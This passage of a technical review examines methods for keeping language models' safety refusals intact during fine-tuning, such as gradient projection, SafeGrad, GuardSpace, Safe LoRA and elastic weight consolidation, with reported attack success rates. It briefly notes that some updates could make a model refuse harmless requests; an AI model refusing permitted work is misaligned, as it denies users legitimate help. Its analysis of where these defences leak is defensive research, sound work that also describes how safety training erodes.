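Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, project only when the new task conflicts with the old ones. Their method keeps some old examples and, at each step, computes a reference gradient r on a random batch of them. The update depends on the sign of the inner product:

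- g̃ = g, if g·r ≥ 0
- g̃ = g − (g·r / r·r) r, if g·r < 0

This is the smallest change to g that, to first order, stops the step from raising the loss on the old examples. If g = (3, 4) and r = (−1, 0), the inner product is −3 and the update becomes (0, 4). If r = (1, 0), the inner product is 3 and the update stays (3, 4), because the same step improves both tasks. Orthogonal gradient descent would use (0, 4) in both cases and lose 36% of the progress on the new task.

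The conflict test therefore preserves more of the new learning, but it lets the old behaviour change in one direction. If r comes from refusals, A-GEM allows any update that makes refusals more likely, and after many such updates the model might refuse harmless requests too. Zhang and colleagues credit such updates for the cases where attack success rates fell below those of their original models.

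A-GEM needs less computation than an earlier method, GEM, which sets a separate constraint for each old task and solves an optimisation problem to satisfy them all. A-GEM replaces these with one constraint on the average loss across old tasks, so a step can satisfy it while making one old task worse. For example, if the reference gradient is averaged over refusals about fraud and malware, an update could strengthen the refusals about fraud and weaken those about malware.

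Farajtabar and colleagues compared the two rules on small image classifiers. Each of five tasks used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 60.6% with ordinary training, 79.5% with orthogonal gradient descent and 85.5% with A-GEM. A network trained on all the tasks together reached 93.2%. Orthogonal gradient descent and ordinary training both reached 92.4% on the fifth task, so protecting the earlier tasks did not visibly impair learning of the new one.

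Shuffling the pixels makes the tasks unusually easy to separate. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), orthogonal projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially, as they do when a language model reads English in every task. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove that the method resists forgetting in a regime where the network's output is effectively a linear function of its weights. Real networks depart from that regime as they train, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that their method performed worse with large learning rates.

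Memory is another obstacle. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task. For a model with 8 billion weights, that would be 1.6 trillion numbers per task. A developer can avoid this by training only a LoRA correction or by protecting far fewer directions.

### When the safety gradient vanishes

A-GEM's reference gradient is a poor measure of how much a behavior depends on particular weights when the model already does well on the reference examples. The gradient of a loss is the gradient of the model's output scores multiplied by the model's error. If a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to the right token in a refusal, the error on that token is about 0.001, so the loss gradient is tiny even if the refusal depends heavily on certain weights.

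Averaging can hide this dependence completely, because the gradients of individual examples cancel out at a minimum of the average safety loss. For example, two refusals with gradients of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) average to zero, although both depend on the first weight. In practice, the remaining average gradient is mostly noise from the choice of batch. A-GEM's formula doesn't depend on the length of the reference gradient, so it still removes the full component along that noisy direction. In a model with billions of weights, removing one random direction barely affects learning and gives almost no protection.

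Orthogonal gradient descent avoids the problem by storing gradients of the output scores, which don't necessarily shrink when the error does. The Fisher matrix avoids the cancellation because it averages products of gradients instead of the gradients themselves. In the example with two refusals, its entry for the first weight is 4.

Zhang and colleagues take their safety gradient from a single refusal they wrote themselves: "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The model would probably have worded its own refusal differently, so the loss on this sentence may have started well above zero and given a usable gradient. But such a gradient reflects the wording of the refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

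### What the optimiser does to a projected gradient

The derivation assumes that the model moves exactly along the projected gradient, but most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which change the gradient before applying it. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (the momentum) and the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large past gradients take relatively smaller steps.

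This rescaling can add a protected component back into a projected update. In the earlier example, where refusals depend on the sum of two weights, the projected update was (1, −1). If past gradients were ten times as large for the second weight as for the first, Adam's scaling turns (1, −1) into (1, −0.1), and the sum changes by 0.9. The problem doesn't arise when the protected directions are individual weights, because rescaling a zero still gives zero.

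*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures this leakage by dividing the length of the part of the rescaled update inside the protected subspace by the length of the whole update. In the example, the leakage is 0.63.

Momentum causes another leak. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that projecting only new gradients leaves old momentum in the protected subspace. If Adam keeps 90% of its momentum at each step, 35% of the old component remains after ten steps. According to *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026), momentum never acquires a protected component if the protected subspace stays fixed and every gradient is projected, so only the rescaling leaks. Methods that recompute the subspace or project only when gradients conflict don't meet these conditions, so their momentum includes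 earlier gradients that they projected differently or not at all.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the gradient is. *Subspace Networks* (2025), a paper on decentralised training, proves that if all the gradients stay inside one subspace, AdamW gradually suppresses the parts of the weights outside it. The same applies to a projection defence, since the projected gradients cannot rebuild the protected part of the weights as decay shrinks it. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, decay alone shrinks the weights by only 0.2% over 10,000 steps. At 0.0001 and 0.1, it shrinks them by 63% over 100,000 steps, so decay matters most in long runs. With LoRA, decay may help, because it shrinks the correction and pulls the model back towards its original weights.

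The remedy is to project the optimiser's final step instead of the gradient. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that earlier projection methods had used only plain gradient descent, and that combining them with Adam led to severe forgetting on a sequence of video games. Projecting Adam's output solved the problem. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) compares the options on a toy task and finds that only projecting the applied update keeps it exactly outside the protected subspace while leaving performance on held-out text nearly unchanged. Another option is to define "perpendicular" to match the optimiser's rescaling. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) does this for an optimiser that rescales by Fisher information.

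Zhang and colleagues used AdamW and still reported strong protection. Twenty epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on code raised the attack success rate of their Llama model from 1.5% to 45.0%, but with projection the rate stayed close to zero. Recomputing the safety gradient at every step may correct for leakage that would build up if the subspace were fixed.

### SafeGrad

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply A-GEM's rule to safety. They consider a company that fine-tunes an aligned model on data from a customer, some of which is harmful. Their method, SafeGrad, works as follows at each step:

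1. Compute the task gradient g on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the alignment gradient r on a batch of trusted examples, which are harmful prompts with safe responses.
3. If g·r is negative, replace g with g − (g·r / r·r) r.
4. Add ρr to the result, where ρ is a weight that is normally 1, and update the model.

The last step goes beyond A-GEM because it trains the model on safety as well as blocking harmful updates. The alignment gradient comes from a KL penalty, a loss that grows as the model's output probabilities on the harmful prompts move away from those of the original aligned model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. SafeGrad then has nothing to project against, and can correct drift only after it begins. After a small drift, the gradient is approximately F(θ − θ₀), where F is the Fisher matrix on those prompts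 and θ and θ₀ are the current and original weights. It therefore reflects the weight changes that have most affected the model's answers.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 examples. Most were film-review snippets to classify as positive or negative, and 5% to 25% were harmful prompts with harmful answers. SafeGrad used 100 trusted examples. The harmful score is the share of the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that a separate safety classifier flagged as unsafe. The table compares SafeGrad with SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data, and Lisa, which alternates between task training and safety training.

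| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 15% | Harmful score, 25% | Average task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad's protection barely changed as the share of harmful data rose. The average harmful score was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 53.1% and 45.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad lowered accuracy by about half a point, but on school maths it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%.

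It is less clear how much of this protection comes from the projection. The cosine similarity between the task and alignment gradients (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. Projection removes a share of the task gradient's squared length equal to the squared cosine, which is 0.25% at −0.05 and 2.6% at −0.16. This explains why projection interferes little with learning, but much of the safety could come from the added alignment gradient.

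The choice of alignment loss matters. With only ten trusted examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL penalty and 31.5% with an ordinary loss on the text of the safe responses. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.7% for SafeInstr, 11.7% for SafeGrad with the ordinary loss and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL penalty. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% can't be attributed to the projection alone, because SafeGrad also gives the trusted examples much more weight in each update than SafeInstr does. The ablations vary the loss, its weight and the number of examples, but they all keep the projection on. A run with the KL penalty and no projection would show how much the projection contributes.

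Yi and colleagues also show that the cosine is never negative after projection, and they take this as proof that they have removed the conflict. But the gradient then goes through AdamW. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) warns that passing such a check does not guarantee anything about the change Adam makes to the weights.

The cosine of 0.02 matters most for continual learning on harmless data, because it means that SafeGrad would have little to project. This is compatible with the mostly opposing gradients that Zhang and colleagues found, since the cosine in their runs fluctuated around zero during training, and an average close to zero can include many steps where the gradients conflict. But all of SafeGrad's main results come from data that was at least 5% harmful, so they provide little evidence about slow drift during benign training.

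SafeGrad also needs more computing resources. A 1,000-step run used 7.3 gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by time) with ordinary fine-tuning, 14.4 with SafeGrad and the ordinary loss, and 27.7 with SafeGrad and the KL penalty, which also requires running the original model.

### Protecting capabilities during safety training

Sun and colleagues instead protect general capabilities during safety training, which often makes models less useful. Their method, OGPSA, computes one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples about truthfulness. It then removes both directions from every safety gradient, whether or not that gradient conflicts with them, and recomputes the two directions every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training.

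The researchers trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer safer answers over less safe ones. In the table, higher scores are better. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, SimpleQA measures factual accuracy and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model and test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
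| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
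| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

On Qwen, OGPSA preserved nearly all of the instruction following with little loss of safety. On Llama, it preserved more than half of what ordinary training lost, but the WildChat score was almost 14 points lower.

The paper's headline figure, the average gain over ten tests, rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This figure averages relative changes, so SimpleQA has a very large effect on it because its starting scores are so low. On Llama, the rise in SimpleQA from 0.3% to 3.3% contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole improvement of 13.2 points. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA's average on Llama would be slightly below that of ordinary training. Sun and colleagues do advise readers to look at the individual scores.

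Two of their ablations matter for any projection method. The first varied how often they recomputed the protected directions during preference training on Qwen. SimpleQA accuracy was 3.35% when they recomputed every five steps and 1.50% when they never did, about the same as with no protection (1.57%). The second varied the reference data, and accuracy was 1.94% when they protected only the helpfulness direction and 3.17% when they protected only the truthfulness direction. The method mainly protects the behavior its reference examples cover, so a safety version built on refusals might not protect honesty at all.

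OGPSA shows that projecting gradients away from just two directions can preserve some behaviours in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its experiments do not test whether an aligned model stays safe when it is later trained on new tasks. Protecting safety may be harder in one respect, because a well-aligned model makes few errors on refusals and so produces small gradients there, whereas its many errors on general text give OGPSA substantial gradients to work with. On the other hand, safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions, which should make safety easier to cover with a small subspace.

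*Beyond Retention* (Meng, 2026) describes a related method called Orthogonal Subspace Wake-up. Before each new task, the method briefly trains a temporary copy of the model on a few old examples, collects the gradients and protects their main directions. Meng says this guarantees "structural safety", which here means that coding skills stay intact and doesn't refer to alignment.

Meng tested projection on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned, in order, to classify opinions, summarise meetings, write Python code and answer science questions. The final coding score was 10.57 with projection, 10.50 with no protection and 8.37 with replay of old examples. Projection did slightly worse than no protection on the first two tasks. The experiment shows that replay can damage coding skills, but gives almost no evidence that projection protects them.

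## Confining adapters to safe subspaces

When Adam rescales a projected gradient, the result can regain a protected component. Developers can avoid this by restricting the form of the weight change itself. With LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is BA, and a fixed matrix P can go on either side of it. PBA limits what the adapter can add to the layer's output, while BAP limits which inputs the adapter responds to. If P stays in place throughout training, the restriction holds whatever the optimiser does to B and A.

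### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, apply such a matrix on the output side, after fine-tuning has finished. For each layer, they subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V, then build the projection onto the subspace spanned by V's columns:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

For each layer, Safe LoRA compares the finished update BA with its projection, ĈBA. If their cosine similarity falls below a threshold, the projection replaces the update. Otherwise, the update is left unchanged. A good balance of safety and usefulness required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method needs both the aligned and unaligned checkpoints but no additional data.

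The gradient methods remove the part of an update inside the protected subspace, whereas Safe LoRA keeps that part and discards the rest. Hsu and colleagues assume that an update becomes unsafe when it deviates from the directions in which alignment moved the weights. But reversing an update's sign doesn't change whether it lies in the subspace. An update of −V would turn an aligned layer back into the base layer, yet it lies entirely inside the subspace, so its similarity is 1 and the exact method would leave it unchanged.

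The exact formula also fails if V is square and invertible, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix and projection changes nothing. The attention matrices adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, yet the researchers report a harmfulness score of only 1.18 on the 1-to-5 scale after training on 100 harmful examples, so the matrices may have been close enough to singular for rounding errors to matter.

Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It takes 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17, and it lowered the harmfulness score further, to 1.055. Unlike a true projection, this matrix multiplies each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is that direction's singular value. These multipliers add up to ‖V‖. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, they would average 1 only if alignment had changed a typical weight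 by about 1, which is far larger than a typical weight. The fast version therefore shrinks most directions nearly to zero, and some of the safety it restores may come from undoing the fine-tuning in the selected layers.

### SaLoRA

SaLoRA, published in 2025, also works on the output side, but its matrix is in place before training starts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe it as projecting what the adapter adds into a subspace perpendicular to the model's original safety features. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who projected gradients away from ten safety directions.) If the columns of U are the output directions to protect, the change has the form

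(I − UUᵀ)BA

The first factor is a fixed safety module that the developer computes from safety examples, and only B and A are trainable. On a harmful prompt, the adapter can't add anything along the protected directions, but it can still add to all the others, and later layers may respond to that.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA but left it out of their comparison because, according to the 2025 preprint of their paper, it consistently did worse than every other defence they tested. However, SaLoRA competes with their own method, and it may have needed different settings in their set-up.

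### O-LoRA

O-LoRA aims to reduce forgetting between tasks by freezing the base weights and requiring each task's LoRA update to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, as Singh, Zaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making LoRA Identifiable*. It applies this constraint during fine-tuning and needs the earlier adapters but no old data. Storing those adapters takes more memory with each task. At rank 8, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers, so 100 tasks add about 6.6 million, or 39% of the matrix's size. Singh and colleagues avoid this growth by merging each new adapter into a single shared one, but their method is also designed to preserve tasks rather than alignment.

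Freezing the base weights does not guarantee that the alignment stored in them will survive, because the model's behaviour depends on the sum W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …, and an adapter can cancel something that W₀ still contains. Suppose a layer produces a refusal score from the weights (1, 1), so that a harmful input of (1, 1) scores 2. If the first task's adapter adds (−1, −1), the score falls to 0. O-LoRA allows this because there is no earlier adapter to be orthogonal to. The second adapter must be perpendicular to (−1, −1), so it can add only multiples of (1, −1), and the constraint prevents it from restoring the score.

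A developer could put the alignment training into the first adapter, so that all later ones have to be orthogonal to it. Even then, orthogonal adapters can respond to the same input. An input of (1, 1) activates both an adapter with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1). To protect refusals, a constraint has to account for the inputs that trigger them.

### The null-space guarantee

Suppose a layer has a weight matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). A harmful prompt reaches it as the input x = (1, 1), and the output Wx is (2, 4). Fine-tuning then adds a change W′ with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Both rows give zero when multiplied by x, so

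(W + W′)x = Wx + W′x = (2, 4) + (0, 0) = (2, 4)

The change W′ can be as large as the task requires without altering the layer's output on x, as long as W′x = 0. The output is then also unchanged on any multiple of x. If W′ maps several sampled inputs to zero, the output is unchanged throughout their span.

The guarantee holds only for inputs in the span. The input (1, 0) is outside it, and its output changes from (2, 1) to (3, 3). The guarantee also fails if an earlier layer changes, because the same harmful prompt can then reach this layer as a different input. If it arrives as (1.1, 0.9), the change adds (0.2, 0.4) to the output, and the unchanged part W also gives a different result than before.

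Protection also reduces the adapter's capacity. If the developer samples (1, 0) as well as (1, 1), the two inputs span the whole plane, and the only change that satisfies both conditions is zero. In a real layer, the adapter can respond only to the part of a task input that lies outside the span of the harmful inputs.

### GuardSpace

Zhang, Yang and colleagues build this guarantee into a method called GuardSpace, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It needs the aligned model and a few hundred harmful prompts, and it works as follows:

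1. Run 520 harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. Compute C = XXᵀ, which records how strongly these inputs use each direction.
2. Apply SVD to WC and multiply the result by C⁻¹, which recovers W as a sum of components. (If C has no inverse, add a small amount to its diagonal.) Components with large singular values contribute most to the layer's output on harmful prompts. The 128 components with the smallest values become the starting adapter, B₀A₀.
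3. Collect inputs from 520 prompts in another dataset, compute C for them and find its eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. The sampled inputs have no part along these directions, which form the null space. With the eigenvectors as the columns of Q, compute P = QQᵀ.
4. Freeze W − B₀A₀P, and train B and A in a layer with weights W − B₀A₀P + BAP.

At the start of training, B and A equal B₀ and A₀, so the layer's weights are exactly W. Training changes these weights by W′ = (BA − B₀A₀)P. Because PX = 0, W′X = 0 for any values of B and A. If every trained layer has its own projector, the whole network's output on the sampled prompts also stays the same, because each layer produces the same output as before.

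The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the equations. If each of the 520 prompts has ten tokens, they supply 5,200 input vectors to a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, which may leave no exact null space. The paper's overview diagram labels the relevant eigenvalues "≈ 0", so the method seems to treat small eigenvalues as zero. The sampled inputs also come only from prompts. They cover the position that determines the first word of the answer, but not the inputs produced when the model processes its own answer to generate the rest.

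In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks (classifying film reviews, classifying news, solving school maths problems and summarising dialogue), with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score is the same kind of measure Yi and colleagues used for SafeGrad. AsFT, a competing method, penalises the part of an update perpendicular to the difference between the aligned and base weights.

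| Method | Harmful score, average of four tasks | Task score, average of four tasks | Harmful score, maths with no harmful data | Harmful score, maths with 20% harmful data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 4.4% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.1% | 62.7% | 8.8% | 60.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 17.8% | 60.4% | 8.8% | 40.8% |
| AsFT | 8.1% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 20.8% |
| GuardSpace | 2.7% | 64.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

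GuardSpace's advantage is clearest when much of the data is harmful. With harmless data, the case closest to ordinary continual learning, AsFT did equally well and plain LoRA did only moderate damage. The scores differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test prompts, so small differences reflect only a few answers. The preprint gave the original model's harmful score as 2.4%, not 4.4%, so there is little reason to think GuardSpace made the model safer than it was before.

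GuardSpace's adapters had rank 128, while the preprint lists a rank of 8 for the LoRA baseline. GuardSpace therefore had far more trainable parameters in each matrix it adapted, which favours it in the accuracy comparison for reasons unrelated to safety.

On four other models trained on maths, the average harmful score was 7.6% with GuardSpace, 11.7% with Safe LoRA and 53.5% with ordinary LoRA. Safe LoRA was slightly safer on Mistral-7B (12.0% against 12.4%). On Gemma-2-9B, mixing safety examples into the training data matched GuardSpace's harmful score of 2.8% and gave higher accuracy (76.2% against 70.2%).

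The projector provides nearly all the protection. The next table shows harmful scores when Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, news | Mistral-7B, maths | Mistral-7B, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 54.8% |
| Special starting adapter only | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
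| Both | 3.6% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |

Splitting the weights does little on its own because ordinary LoRA already freezes all of W. Initializing the adapter from the least safety-relevant components does not stop training from moving it out of them. This initialization mainly helps the model learn, as adding it to the projector raised accuracy in all four cases.

The number of sampled prompts matters, as the two-dimensional example suggests. The harmful score after maths training was 24.8% with 120 prompts and 4.4% with 220, and further prompts made little difference. The preprint also reports that harmfulness rose sharply when the adapter's rank reached 1,024. The researchers attribute this to the adapter taking over components that matter for safety. But an exact guarantee would hold at any rank, so the rise also indicates that the test prompts fell partly outside the protected span.

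### Rotating the weights before freezing them

If refusals depend on the sum of two weights, freezing one weight still lets training change the sum through the other. A developer can instead describe the same two weights by their sum and difference, freeze the sum and train the difference. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole models.

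Their method, WSR-Tune, runs harmful prompts paired with refusals through the aligned model and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix H. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ form the columns of a rotation matrix U, and the layer's weights become W̃ = WU. Each coefficient in W̃ describes how one output responds to one direction in the inputs. WSR-Tune scores every coefficient by the size of its gradient on the safety examples, freezes the top 10% in each layer and trains the rest. Because training updates the rotated coefficients directly, Adam's rescaling cannot move the frozen ones.

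GuardSpace blocks a direction for every output, whereas WSR-Tune can freeze it for some outputs and leave it trainable for others. WSR-Tune therefore leaves more room for learning but does not guarantee that outputs on harmful inputs stay the same.

Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra safety training, then trained it for three epochs on school maths with no harmful examples. They averaged the attack success rate across plain harmful requests and three jailbreak methods, which disguise or reword such requests.

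| Method | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights trainable | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Safety examples added to the data | 13.6% | 38.4% |
| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% |
| Important weights frozen, no rotation | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from freezing important weights. The rotation lowered the attack success rate by a further 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. As a check, the researchers reordered the layer's outputs and flipped some of their signs, which should affect training only through rounding. The attack success rate still rose from 6.9% to 8.4%, and accuracy from 39.0% to 40.0%. The benefit of the rotation is therefore not much larger than the variation between equivalent runs.

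Tests on held-out examples give more direct evidence that the rotation makes the choice of weights more selective. The frozen coefficients covered 53% of the squared size of the inputs for safety examples and 36% for maths, compared with 32% and 29% without rotation. The overlap with maths is still large, which is consistent with the evidence that safety and capability share directions.

Kim and colleagues also made a LoRA version, WSR-LoRA, which freezes 30% of the entries in each of the two adapter factors. They compared it with Safe LoRA and SaLoRA. Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rate, then the task accuracy.

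| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | WSR-LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 25.9% / 36.2% | 8.3% / 31.1% | 30.8% / 38.7% | 7.4% / 33.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, news | 7.5% / 92.8% | 5.7% / 83.2% | 9.7% / 92.7% | 8.0% / 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, harder maths | 8.2% / 24.8% | 6.3% / 23.0% | 9.4% / 22.4% | 6.8% / 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harder maths | 5.8% / 25.3% | 3.9% / 22.0% | 6.6% / 23.2% | 4.2% / 24.0% |
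| Llama-3.1-8B base with safety training, school maths | 47.5% / 57.2% | 10.3% / 48.4% | 48.4% / 56.4% | 10.4% / 59.3% |

Safe LoRA had the lowest attack success rate in four of the five rows, but it always learned less than WSR-LoRA, sometimes by about ten points. Safe LoRA may work partly by undoing the fine-tuning, which would explain this pattern. SaLoRA was less safe than ordinary LoRA in every row, which agrees with the GuardSpace team's failed reproduction. WSR-LoRA gave the best compromise overall, but no protection on the news task.

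Each result comes from a single run, and the main test counts any answer that doesn't begin with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On plain harmful requests, the Llama-2 model's attack success rate was zero even after ordinary training on maths, so all the differences between methods on that task come from jailbreaks. Preparing the rotation took about ten minutes on one high-end chip, compared with 39 minutes for training all the weights. Kim and colleagues discuss GuardSpace but did not use it as a baseline, and the two papers use different tests and training data, so we cannot tell from their figures which method protects better.

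## Holding important weights near their aligned values

Selective consolidation lets every weight move, but adds a penalty to the loss that grows with each weight's distance from its aligned value, and grows fastest for the weights that matter most to the aligned behaviour. This is a softer constraint than projection, which removes part of an update completely, however much that part would help the new task.

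### Elastic weight consolidation

Most of these methods derive from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for image classifiers and Atari games. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for important weights. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies EWC to language models by treating safety alignment as the old task. The model then trains on

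L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

where θ₀ holds the aligned weights (the anchor), Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i on the old task's examples, and λ sets the overall strength.

The penalty stands in for the safety loss Lₛ, so later training needs no safety data. It comes from the same expansion as the guarantee for projected gradients, in which a change Δ in the weights alters the safety loss by about gₛᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

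If the aligned weights are at a minimum of the safety loss, the gradient gₛ is zero and only the curvature term remains. If the model also predicts the safety examples almost perfectly, the curvature matrix H is close to the Fisher matrix times the number of examples, as Huszár (2017) explains in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and replaces the number of examples with λ. It assumes that the first-order term is zero and limits the curvature term, whereas projection removes the first-order term and leaves the curvature term unchanged.

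That assumption is doubtful for an aligned model, whose weights are a compromise between refusing and being helpful. The gradient of the loss on refusals alone may not be zero, and the penalty leaves it out. The approximation also holds only near the aligned weights.

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix ignores how weights act together. In the earlier example, refusals depend on the sum of two weights and every entry of the matrix is 1. The full formula gives a penalty of 2 for a change of (1, 1), which alters the sum, and 0 for a change of (1, −1), which doesn't. The diagonal gives 1 for both, which is too low for the harmful change and too high for the harmless one. The error grows with the number of weights. If 100 weights contribute equally to a refusal and each moves by 0.1 in the same direction, the full penalty is 50 and the diagonal penalty is 0.5.

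Fisher information averages the squared gradient of the loss over the model's own outputs, but some implementations estimate Fᵢ from fixed answers instead. *Act on What You See* (2026) does this to preserve a navigation robot's social behaviour while a second stage of training teaches it to slow down or stop before collisions. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.999, using the refusal as the fixed answer makes the estimate about 1,000 times too small, compared with nine times at a probability of 0.9. Raising λ scales every estimate equally, so it cannot correct an error that varies between examples, and the weights behind the firmest refusals get too little protection.

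### How far a weight moves

Suppose a weight w is 0 in the aligned model and the new task would prefer it to be 1. With a task loss of (w − 1)²/2 and a penalty of kw²/2, the total is lowest where w − 1 + kw = 0, so

w = 1/(1 + k)

An important weight with k = 9 moves to 0.10, only a small part of the way to the value that is best for the new task. An unimportant weight with k = 0.1 moves to 0.91, which is most of the way.

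An equal penalty does worse. If both weights had the average stiffness of 4.55, both would move to 0.18, the combined task loss would be 0.67 instead of 0.41, and the estimated rise in the safety loss would be 0.15 instead of 0.09. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar problem with shuffled-digit tasks, where an equal penalty on every weight left too little capacity for the second task. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), who replicated their work in a paper of the same title, found that EWC reduced forgetting but slightly impaired new learning.

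No finite penalty guarantees that an important weight will stay near its aligned value. If the task loss were nine times as steep, the weight with k = 9 would move to 0.50.

### Choosing the anchor

Suppose that ten tasks arrive one after another, and each has its lowest loss when the important weight is 1. If the developer resets the anchor to the latest weights after each task, every task closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The weight moves to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27, and reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 after ten tasks. If the developer keeps the anchor at the aligned model, the weight stays at 0.10. Each step looks small under both rules, so a developer who checks only the change since the last update would miss the difference.

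Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead add a separate penalty for each task, anchored at the weights the model had when it finished that task. Huszár argues for a single penalty anchored at the latest weights, with each weight's importance summed over all past tasks. In the example, each new task adds 1 to the weight's importance.

| Rule | After 1 task | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
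| Latest weights, importance stays at 9 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Latest weights, importance added up | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| A separate anchor for each stage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Aligned weights only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Huszár objects that separate anchors count the early tasks more than once and so favour them. The weights after the second task already reflect the penalty from the first, so adding a penalty around the weights from each task counts the first task twice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues defended the penalty as "empirically valid" in the title of their 2018 reply, which is cited in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights* (2022).

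Huszár's rule is better justified for ordinary continual learning because its value of 0.53 is exactly what training on all ten tasks and the safety penalty together would give. But the rule treats alignment as one of eleven tasks, so alignment's influence shrinks as more tasks arrive. A developer who wants refusals to survive any number of tasks needs the bias that Huszár objects to.

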